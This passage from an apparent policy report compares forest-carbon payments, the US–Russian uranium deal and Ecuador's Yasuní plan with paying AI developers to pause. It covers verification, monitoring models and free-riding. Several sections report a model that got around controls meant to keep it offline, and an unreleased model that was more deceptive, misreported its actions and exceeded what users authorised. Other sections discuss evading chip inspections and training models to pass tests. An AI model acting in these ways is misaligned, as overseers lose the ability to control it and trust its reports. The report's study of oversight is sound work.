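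Mitchard and colleagues also thought the comparison sites were poor. A rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo was set up to stop a logging concession from starting, but none of its four comparison sites was in a logging concession and three were in savanna. Of 30 comparisons, 24 failed stricter tests. They also found two arithmetic errors. One was comparing the real savings with the credits that projects had expected to issue instead of the smaller number they did issue. Correcting both errors raised the share of genuine credits from 6.1% in the published version to 9.8%.

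The complaint about arithmetic matters least, since 9.8% is still a very poor result. The complaints about data and comparison sites could matter much more, and Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) partly tested them in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*. They combined six evaluations, which covered 44 projects and used several methods. For 36 projects, they compared the projects' own maps with an independent European satellite product. The satellite product showed more clearing than the projects' maps, a median of 0.26% of the forest a year against 0.17%. Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different product, so this comparison does not show that West's figures for dry woodland are sound. But the evaluations that relied on the European product also found that projects had received too many credits.

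Swinfield and colleagues also compared reference areas with project areas. In the 17 projects that published a map, the reference areas were easier to reach and had less forest to begin with, and both traits are associated with faster clearing. Choosing such areas explained roughly 57% of the excess credits, and the models that predicted future clearing explained about 78%. The shares total more than 100% because the projects' own maps appear to miss some clearing, which made their claims smaller. These shares are rough because they come from only 17 projects.

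Unobserved local differences could still bias all these comparisons. One analysis, covered in Carbon Pulse's *Over-crediting in REDD+ not driven by “unobserved” variables* (2026), found that they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The largest recent evaluation, published in *Science* in October 2025, covered 52 projects in 14 countries. About a third of its project units had lost significantly less forest than their controls, and 17% had lost more, according to iDiv, the German biodiversity research centre where one of the authors works. In Colombia, the deforestation risk claimed for most projects was more than ten times the study's own estimate.

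| Estimate | Share of the claim that was real |
|---|---|
| West and colleagues, expected credits | 6.2% |
| Mitchard and colleagues, correcting only the arithmetic | 9.8% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, hectares of deforestation avoided | about 9% |
| The 2025 study in *Science*, tradable credits | 13.2% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies are not fully independent. Swinfield and colleagues included West's results and an analysis by the lead author of the *Science* study, and West was a co-author. The overall figure also depends heavily on a few very large projects. Together, the projects claimed nearly eleven times what they had saved, but without the nine biggest sellers, the rest claimed about four times what they had saved.

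In the combined evidence, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation, although for many the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Guizar-Coutiño's study of 40 projects found 47% less deforestation than on comparable land, according to *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025). But the comparable land was losing only about 0.4% of its forest a year, so nearly halving the loss saved very few hectares. Buyers had paid mainly to prevent deforestation that would not have happened even without the projects.

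### What Norway got from Guyana

Guyana, on the north coast of South America, still has more than 85% of its original forest. In 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million over five years to preserve it. Guyana would receive the full rate if it lost no more than about 0.056% of its forest a year, less as the loss approached 0.1%, and nothing if the loss exceeded 0.1%. Norway also paid for a satellite monitoring system and checked Guyana's figures before releasing the money.

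Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss*, compared Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana" built from other countries with a lot of forest and little clearing. Gold mining causes most of Guyana's deforestation, and the price of gold had soared, so they expected tree loss to rise. It rose in the synthetic country but stayed roughly level in the real one. The programme reduced tree loss by 35% between 2010 and 2015, which kept 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. If Norway paid the full $250 million, each tonne cost it about $20.

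After the payments ended in 2015, the same satellite data showed tree loss more than doubling, to above the level in the synthetic country. Guyana's forestry commission disputed this using sharper images and blamed a severe El Niño, a climate pattern that brought drought and killed trees across South America. Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) reports that by 2018 both sets of data showed losses back at their earlier level. Because the spike disappeared without new payments, it looks more like the result of bad weather than of miners responding to the end of the payments, though both may have contributed.

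It is also unclear how the payments reduced clearing. The economist Tim Laing, who has studied the programme, pointed out that little of the money was spent inside Guyana while the deal was running. Norway was not paying the miners who did the clearing. Perhaps the prospect of payment made the government stricter with them, but the study cannot show this.

Roopsind and colleagues found no satisfactory way to tell whether miners had moved from Guyana to neighbouring Suriname. Any such leakage would have made the programme look more effective than it was, because Suriname was one of the countries in the synthetic Guyana used as the baseline, and more mining there would have raised the baseline's forest loss.

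Norway's deal with Indonesia raises a related difficulty. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, found that a freeze on new permits to exploit forest had cut emissions. At the agreed $5 a tonne, the reduction was worth far more than the payment Norway proposed, which the two governments later fell out over. This is good evidence that the freeze worked, but it doesn't show that Indonesia would have refused to impose one without the offer.

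### What the Amazon Fund rewarded

Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to receive donations as a reward for reducing deforestation. Norway has given more than $1 billion, most of the total. The Fund initially measured success against the average forest loss in 1996–2005, about 19,600 square kilometres a year.

By the time the Fund opened, Brazil was already well below that. According to the government's satellite survey, yearly clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,900 in 2008. It reached a low of 4,600 in 2012, so nearly two-thirds of the fall came before the Fund existed. West and colleagues credit the decline to government policies introduced after 2004, including satellite alerts, stricter inspections and new protected areas.

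The Fund paid for a real fall in deforestation. It can hardly have caused the part of the fall that came before it existed, unless Brazil was acting in the hope of a reward. It more plausibly contributed to some of the later fall, because the donations paid for land registers, firefighting and support for environmental inspectors. How much it added is hard to say, since the policies it supported were already reducing deforestation.

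Later events suggest that donations helped a government that wanted to protect the forest but had little influence over one that didn't. In 2019 the administration of Jair Bolsonaro dissolved the committees that ran the Fund, and Norway and Germany stopped donating. The Fund still held hundreds of millions of dollars, but this gave the government little reason to change course, and clearing rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. Under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who revived the Fund in 2023, clearing fell by nearly half in two years.

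### Who sets the baseline, and when

All these schemes, including the discredited ones, checked the forest before paying. Verra's projects received credits only after an auditor had confirmed how much forest was left. Paying afterwards protects the buyer if the seller cuts down the trees, but not if the seller exaggerates how many would have been cut down without the scheme.

The better results came where the seller had little control over the baseline. In Uganda, the comparison group was chosen by lottery. In Guyana, the deal covered the whole country, so mining that moved from one district to another still counted as a loss. The researchers who built the comparison for Guyana also had no credits to sell. The credit projects, however, could choose their own reference areas and which of several approved methods to use. Swinfield and colleagues note that the certification bodies also stood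 to gain from issuing more credits.

Newer rules remove part of this freedom. Data companies with no stake in the number of credits do the calculation, using average clearing across a whole state or country over the previous five or six years. Norway's 2019 deal with Gabon is similar. It pays $10 for each tonne by which emissions fall below the country's recent average, after verification, according to AFP's *Paying countries not to chop down forests works, study shows* (2019).

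A historical average is still a prediction, and clearing in regions without any programme has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. If regions join at random, overpayments and underpayments will roughly cancel out. But a government that expects clearing to fall has more reason to join than one that expects it to rise. It could also allow extra clearing just before it joins, to raise its average. Swinfield and colleagues would therefore set the baseline at the end of each period, based on what happened in similar forest outside the scheme. But West and colleagues warn that someone could damage the comparison forest to make the project look good.

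Countries that have always looked after their forests are the hardest to fit into a payment scheme. If payment depends on improving on the past, they earn nothing, which da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues (2007), in *No Forest Left Behind*, saw as a serious flaw in the early plans. If these countries can argue instead that the future will be worse than the past, Dezécache, Salles and Hérault (2018), in *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines*, warn that they might predict "incredibly high" losses and be well paid for doing nothing. A buyer can avoid both problems by paying for all standing forest, as the Tropical Forest Forever Facility proposes to do, but then most of the money goes to trees that nobody was about to cut.

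AI laboratories that have already paused are in much the same position as these countries. They would receive nothing if the baseline for payments were their recent conduct, but could receive almost any amount if it were what they say they might do next.

### Guessing what the seller intended

A timber merchant can count the logs, but someone who pays to keep a forest standing has to estimate how many trees the owner would otherwise have cut. The owner knows their own plans far better than the buyer does. Any payment for not doing something has the same problem.

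In the worked example, a payee that meant to carry on would want at least 6 units to pause, while one that had already decided to pause would accept 1. An offer of 5 would therefore attract only the payee that would have paused anyway. An offer of 20 would attract both, and the payer could not tell from a signature which kind of payee had signed.

Paying might still be right. A pause that changes the payee's plans is worth 40 to the payer, so at a price of 20 the payer breaks even if there is a 50% chance that the payee would otherwise have carried on. At a price of 8, a 20% chance is enough. A payer can accept a lot of doubt about the payee's intentions when the price is low compared with the possible gain, provided the price is still high enough to tempt a payee that intends to go ahead.

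The payer could ask for evidence of intent, such as a felling permit, a new road or an order for machinery. But a bluffing seller can get these too, and insisting on them encourages people to acquire the means to do harm, like the road in Harstad's model. If the payer doesn't insist on such evidence, it will end up paying people who were never going to do harm.

The Ugandan lottery avoided this problem. The researchers could see what similar owners did on average in 61 villages where nobody was paid, so they did not need to know what any particular owner was planning. A payer has no such comparison group for the few frontier AI developers.

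## What a buyer of AI restraint could verify

A payer needs to know what a developer did, even if it cannot know what the developer would have done without payment. A test leaves records that outsiders can read, and an inspection lets them count machines. A delay is harder to check because much of a laboratory's work continues during it, and a capability that nobody develops leaves no evidence.

What a buyer can verify also depends on the payee's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates the methods a country can use alone from those that need access to another country's sites or an agreement about its hardware. For example, a government can photograph a rival's data centres from space without permission, but it needs permission to send in inspectors. A buyer will often have to pay for that access as well as for the restraint.

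### Buying uranium by the tonne

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 bombs. Russian plants diluted it into fuel for American power stations, which burned it. The last delivery arrived in December 2013.

The Americans could measure the reactor fuel they bought from Russia and work out how much weapons uranium had gone into it. About 90% of weapons uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 4.4% of reactor fuel. Mixing one kilogram of weapons uranium with 29 kilograms of uranium at 1.5% makes roughly 30 kilograms of fuel. American monitors also visited the Russian plants, where instruments on the pipes measured the uranium as it flowed into the mixture. An American company paid Russia for the fuel it delivered and resold it to power stations.

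Even so, the monitors did not watch the Russians take the warheads apart. The deal covered only the material the United States bought and did not establish how much weapons uranium Russia kept.

Ordinary nuclear inspections also start from quantities. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors then take measurements and keep the sites under surveillance. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but a payer cannot dilute them as it could uranium, so a chip that serves customers one day can train a forbidden model the next.

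### Test records and site visits

An outside evaluator can keep the questions from a test, the model's answers and a log of everything the model did. They can also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that others can later check whether the company released the same model that was tested. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes safety tests and their results among the claims a verification system might confirm.

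A good test result cannot show how a model will behave outside the test. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI found in September 2026 that an unreleased model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Evaluators therefore need the logs as well as the model's account of its actions.

A payer can buy an ordinary inspection now, but not one designed to defeat a determined cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a stricter level of audit, in which inspectors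 arrive at short notice, take sample chips apart and watch continuously for deception. The experts who proposed that level consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing auditors in AI companies in the same way. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. The inspected country has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. A buyer should put little value on an inspection right that governments may be too cautious to use.

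The equipment looks cheap. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $10 million to $100 million. The estimate comes from the plan's supporters and covers only hardware, not any secrets inspectors might learn. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center", which would produce a more reliable figure.

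### Finding the chips that nobody declared

An accurate count of declared chips is of limited use if the payee also has undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into three tasks: watching the chips in known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on computing power gets stricter.

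Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify most of these owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which would probably be much smaller.

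Satellites detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program identified every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines their findings with a calculation of how long each cluster would take to break two proposed limits. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

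| Hidden H100 chips | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 9.5 months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like a hospital's | 4 weeks | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

The lower limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and two other proposals use the higher one. A thousand chips in an inconspicuous building could break the lower limit in a month, while breaking the higher limit within a year would take a very large site. A payer could therefore be fairly confident that a payee was keeping to the higher limit, but would have little basis for confidence about the lower one.

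As algorithms improve, a payer would have to keep lowering the higher limit to exclude the same capability, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide.

The table also overstates what the payer could verify, because it assumes that the owner does not try to hide chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than the published research suggests. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% would be around 200,000 chips, although these are probably scattered among many sites.

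New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could also check whether anyone had tampered with a chip's security features. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes testing a random sample, perhaps one in every thousand. If inspectors sample a share p of the chips and n chips have been altered, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in a thousand, that chance is 63% if 1,000 chips have been altered, but less than 10% if 100 have.

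### Has the laboratory really paused?

A payer that has bought a delay needs to know what the known chips are doing. The payee will probably want to keep serving customers with its existing models, on the same kind of chip it would use to train new ones. Training usually requires groups of chips to exchange huge updates, while serving customers mostly involves sending short pieces of text. Inspectors could therefore limit the traffic between groups of chips. They could also rerun a random sample of the recorded work to check that the declared model produces the recorded answers.

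Both methods still need development. If neither works, the payee can turn the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, since an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. A shutdown is also much more expensive, because the payee would lose the income from its existing models as well. Better monitoring would reduce the price of a delay by letting the payee keep earning from those models.

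A buyer who verifies a pause in training may still not see engineers writing code, collecting data and planning the next model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that developers who expect a limit to expire on a fixed date could spend the time preparing for a burst of work afterwards. A buyer who paid for a six-month pause might then delay AI development by much less than six months.

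A buyer whose inspectors can see a company's internal alerts could learn of a problem sooner than one that relies on public statements. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around controls meant to keep it offline. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI reported the incident on 25 September, five days after an inspector with access to the alerts could have known about it.

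### Proving that nobody developed a capability

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims and the conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties. The burden is asymmetric because a buyer could prove that a payee had broken its promise by finding one forbidden model, but even a hundred clean inspections would not prove that the payee had kept it.

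Research needs far fewer chips than training a finished model. Scher cites an investigation of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody can find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer that wanted to be sure of its results would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

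Scher therefore looks at people as well as machines. He estimates that tens of thousands of researchers can contribute to frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. His 28 possible methods include AI reviews of research code, signed statements from several employees who work independently of one another, and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A payer could include a similar reward in the contract, funded by the money a payee would forfeit for cheating.

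Scher guesses that an international ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and assumes that governments would criminalize the research. A company that broke a contract with a donor could lose money, but its researchers would not risk prison.

Publishing research, as Plan A requires, would let outsiders check what a laboratory says it has done. Inspectors could also compare the hours its research chips had run with the published experiments and ask about any unexplained hours. This would help with large projects, but not with a project run on eight chips in an office. As AI systems take over research, inspectors may also have fewer people to interview, although Scher expects fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring machines than to monitoring people.

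Even with better records, each side must still trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes, as Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The two sides could resolve some of this by each choosing half of the inspectors, but they would find it much harder to agree on what a suspicious but ambiguous piece of code meant.

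### What would GPT-6.1 Astra have shown a payer?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

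Suppose a worried government had agreed in August to pay OpenAI to postpone the release by three months. By late autumn, inspectors could have confirmed that customers did not have the model. The government would have paid in full, even though the company's own tests would have caused at least part of the delay without payment.

The forest schemes had trouble finding additional savings partly because owners knew their own plans better than buyers did. Here, even OpenAI may not have known whether a delay would be additional. If its managers expected the model to pass, an auditor who read all their messages in August would have concluded that they intended to release it in October, and that a three-month delay would be fully additional.

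The contract could pay OpenAI for waiting only if the model passed the tests, since the company would presumably hold back a failed model anyway. But this would give OpenAI a reason to prefer easy tests or to train the model for them, so outside evaluators would have to choose and run the tests. The payer would also be spending all its money on delaying models that looked safe, which makes sense only if it thinks the tests miss serious dangers.

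A simpler approach is for the buyer to pay less, to allow for the chance that tests will stop the release anyway. But with so few past cases, the buyer has little evidence for putting that chance at one in four rather than one in two.

The contract would also need to define what the delay covers, because a company that shelves a release can still use the model internally or train its successor. OpenAI did stop some training that month, but it did so because of the 20 September incident, which Mint reports involved a different model.

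### How much monitoring a pause needs

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan calculates when monitoring is good enough and cheap enough for two rival countries to keep to a pause voluntarily. One country is six months ahead of the other, and each can either pause its work on more capable AI or advance in secret.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for controlling advanced AI. If both pause or both race, each expects half of the control, worth 2. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value, so the payoff when both pause is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs:

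| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to this country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| This country advances and the other pauses | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| This country pauses and the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, when they would each get 2.5 if both paused.

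Monitoring can change this if it reveals a secret advance soon enough for the other country to restart its own work. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover an advance, per month, and let w be the number of months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance that they miss the advance for the whole of that time is e^(−mw). A country keeps to the pause if that is worth at least as much as cheating:

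2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w, which is the deterrence bound. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors have a 32% chance of discovering the advance in time, which is enough to make cheating a bad bet in this example. However, 68% of attempts would still succeed.

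The countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. It costs each country 27 × m, and cooperating gives each one 2.5, which is 1.5 more than it would get from a race. A country therefore accepts the deal only if m is no more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which Gan calls the participation bound. A pause is possible as long as the deterrence bound is no higher than the participation bound.

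The pause requires more monitoring as it goes on, even if everybody complies. In Gan's example, installed computing power keeps doubling every six months while the models stay the same. A country that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips and can make the same progress faster, which leaves its rival less time to respond.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Most the countries would accept |
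|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would lose more from it than they gained from the pause.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Halving the monitoring cost extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents any deal. If a country needs one month to restart its work, the pause lasts only until month 14.8. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, no deal is possible at the original monitoring cost.

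A higher risk of catastrophe can also make the deal harder. In this scenario, a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%. A country that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart racing would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the deal then remains possible only until month 10.4.

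The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. If computing power grows during a pause, a secret advance takes less time, so inspectors have to find it sooner. Limits on new chips would slow this process, as would cheaper monitoring. Gan also finds that the deal lasts until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it.

A payer that wants a 90% chance of catching a secret advance within 12 months would need much better monitoring than the countries in Gan's model do. The monitoring level, m, would have to be 0.19. Under Gan's cost assumptions, this would cost each country 5.2 units, more than three times what either gains from the pause.

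### Adding a payment to the game

In Gan's game, the two countries have the same beliefs about the danger, and neither pays the other. The calculation below is this report's own extension of that game, in which one country has a lower estimate of the danger and the more worried country can offer it a payment, P.

The payer keeps Gan's payoffs of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances alone and 1.0 in a race. The payee puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if both pause, 4% if one country advances and 8% if both do. Everything else stays the same, so its payoffs are:

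- Both pause: 0.98 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.74
- The payee advances alone: 0.96 × 5 − 0.8 = 4.0
- Both advance: 0.92 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.96

The payee gains only 0.78 from cooperating, about half as much as the payer, and has more to gain by cheating. The payer hands over P at the end, and only if neither side has advanced. This leaves the payer with a gain of 1.5 − P and the payee with a gain of 0.78 + P. Each side then has its own deterrence bound:

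Payer: m ≥ ln(2.2/(1.5 − P))/12

Payee: m ≥ ln(2.04/(0.78 + P))/12

The two sides would gain 2.2 and 2.04 over a race if each advanced alone and nobody noticed. Participation requires m to be no more than the smaller gain divided by the monitoring cost.

The calculation assumes that a unit of value is worth the same to both sides, that each knows what the other believes, and that each has 12 months to respond to an advance. It also assumes that by the end everyone can see whether anyone has advanced, and that P already accounts for the chance that a catastrophe prevents payment.

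| Payment | Monitoring needed | Most both would accept at a cost of 27 | Most both would accept at a cost of 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 0.32 | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| 0.60 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.067 |

At Gan's cost of 27, a deal is impossible whatever the payment. A payment of 0.32 comes closest, but the pause would still need more monitoring than the two sides would accept. At half that cost, a deal is possible with any payment from about 0.13 to 0.55, but not without one. A smaller payment leaves the payee too tempted to cheat. With a larger one, the payer gains too little from the pause, and it could keep the money by advancing in secret itself.

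If monitoring costs less than about 9.7, the payee would join a pause without payment. Between 9.7 and about 21.2, payment can bring about a pause that would not otherwise happen. Above 21.2, the two sides cannot agree on any price, so a payer facing a monitoring cost of 27 should spend its money on making monitoring cheaper before it offers any to the payee.

The payment would also have to rise over time. Suppose the payee is the follower and the time it needs to catch up shrinks as in Gan's example. With a monitoring cost of 13.5, the lowest payment that works rises from 0.13 at the start to about 0.27 after a year, and by month 24 no payment works. A fixed payment could therefore become too small while the payee was still complying.

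### When to hand over the money

The timing of payment also matters in the same extended game. If the payer hands over all the money at the start and cannot get it back, only payments from about 0.30 to 0.42 support a deal at a cost of 13.5. The payee keeps the money whether or not it cheats, so the payment persuades it to sign but gives it no reason to comply. The lowest payment that works is more than twice the lowest that works when the money comes at the end.

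A buyer could compromise by paying in instalments after clean inspections, but inspectors can miss a secret advance. At the monitoring rate in the middle row of the table, they would have about a 14% chance of detecting one within three months. A payee that began cheating on the first day would therefore collect its first quarterly instalment about six times out of seven. If it could collect the whole payment unless inspectors caught it, the lowest payment that works would rise from 0.13 to about 0.17. The increase is small because most of the temptation to cheat comes from the advantage of breaking out, not from the payment.

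A payer could divide the money according to what inspectors can check. It could pay immediately for test records, access for inspectors and chips that inspectors have seen switched off. These have ordinary costs, and the payer gets something even if the payee later leaves the agreement. The payer should hold back the larger payment, for a completed delay or an abandoned capability, until any secret advance would probably have come to light. That may be some time after the pause ends, since the CFC-11 case took about five years to be discovered.

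The contract also has to allow for a payee that leaves openly. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The payer could hold back at least four months of payments and release them only if inspectors kept full access during the notice period. Otherwise the payee could announce its departure, shut out the inspectors and use those months to get ahead.

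Holding back money protects the payer but shifts risk to the payee. A payee that has given up two years of work for a payment due in the third year has to trust that the payer will still be willing and able to pay.

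## Who would pay, and would they keep paying?

Most of the bargains described so far have a single payer. In practice, many governments, firms and donors fear advanced AI, and a pause that one of them bought would also protect those that paid nothing. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay, which economists call free-riding. The payee worries that the money will stop after it has given something up.

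### Deciding whether to come to the table

Coase's theorem suggests that worried governments could bargain among themselves and split the cost. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this leaves out an earlier decision. If taking part is really voluntary, each government first decides on its own whether to join the negotiations, and only those that join bargain over who pays. A government that stays out still benefits from whatever the others agree.

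Suppose ten governments would each gain 8 units from a pause that costs 20. Any three could fund it and still come out ahead, because together they would gain 24. If exactly three join, each pays 6.67 and ends up 1.33 better off, while the other seven gain 8 each without paying. None of the three would leave, because the deal would collapse, and none of the seven would join, because it would have to share the bill. The arrangement is therefore stable once it exists, but every government would prefer to be one of the seven that don't pay.

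If nothing settles which three should pay, each government has to guess what the others will do. In this example, the guesses balance when each government joins with a probability of about 9%. At least three then join only about 6% of the time, so the ten usually miss a deal worth four times its price. Adding governments makes the deal more valuable and less likely:

| Worried governments | Their total gain from the pause | Chance that at least three join |
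|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 100% |
| 4 | 32 | 23% |
| 5 | 40 | 13% |
| 10 | 80 | 6% |
| 20 | 160 | 4% |

With only three governments, each knows that the deal will fail without it, so all of them join.

Dixit and Olson also find that very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient outcome. Three payers that gain 1.33 each would not join the negotiations if taking part cost each of them 1.5. Their remedy is a form of coercion, like the taxes a state imposes on its citizens to pay for something they all want, but nobody can tax a state that would rather not contribute.

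People may cooperate better than this theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants played a game of this kind. They fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, especially in larger groups.

Free-riding is also less of a threat when one payer has much more at stake than the rest. In the worked example, the payer valued the pause at 40 units and would have paid 20 for it even if nobody else contributed. If several governments had that much at stake, each might still wait for another to pay, like the buyers in Harstad's forest model.

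### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, told the United Nations that his country would leave 846 million barrels of oil, a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return he wanted at least $3.6 billion from other countries, about half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Ecuador Yasuni ITT Initiative*. Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund for the money in August 2010.

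*Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013) reports that by August 2013 Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of what it had asked for. Its fundraisers had spent $7.3 million to raise that amount. Amazon Watch, a campaign group, counted another $116 million in pledges. In April the head of Ecuador's fundraising campaign had claimed $336.8 million, according to Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013), but most of that had clearly never reached the fund.

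Correa cancelled the plan, saying, "The world has failed us". Ecuador had given larger donors certificates guaranteeing a refund, but donors of less than $50,000 had no such guarantee, according to Ecuador Times' *The Government will reimburse Yasuni taxpayers exceeding $ 50,000* (2013).

The state oil company began pumping in 2016. In an August 2023 referendum, 59% of voters chose to end drilling in that part of the park. The government closed the first well a year later and said closing the rest would take several more years.

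The offer gave donors a strong reason to free-ride, since a country that contributed $50 million would have covered 1.4% of the price and could not have saved the forest alone. Some donors also disliked the bargain itself. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to contribute because he objected to paying a country for not doing something and feared setting a precedent. Donors also had to consider whether a later president might drill anyway. The worldwide appeal for Yasuní failed almost completely, but we can't tell from this case how much of the failure was due to free-riding.

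### When the payee is richer than the payer

The ozone fund, Norway's forest deals and the Yasuní plan all involved richer countries paying poorer ones, for whom fairly small sums could make a difference. In AI, the parties that see the least need for restraint include the US government and some of the world's richest companies.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. That is roughly $2 billion a day, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Few potential payers have money on that scale:

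| Source of money | Amount | Equivalent in the four firms' spending |
|---|---|---|
| All grants by Coefficient Giving, a large AI safety donor, for every cause | over $4 billion | 2 days |
| A tenth of Anthropic's yearly revenue, as Reuters reported it in August 2026 | $6.5 billion | 3 days |
| 3% of Norway's oil fund, roughly what its government may spend each year | about $60 billion | 30 days |
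| All official development aid in 2024 | about $212 billion | 15 weeks |

Most of this money already has other uses. Norway's government relies on the oil fund for its ordinary budget, and Anthropic needs its revenue to pay for computing power.

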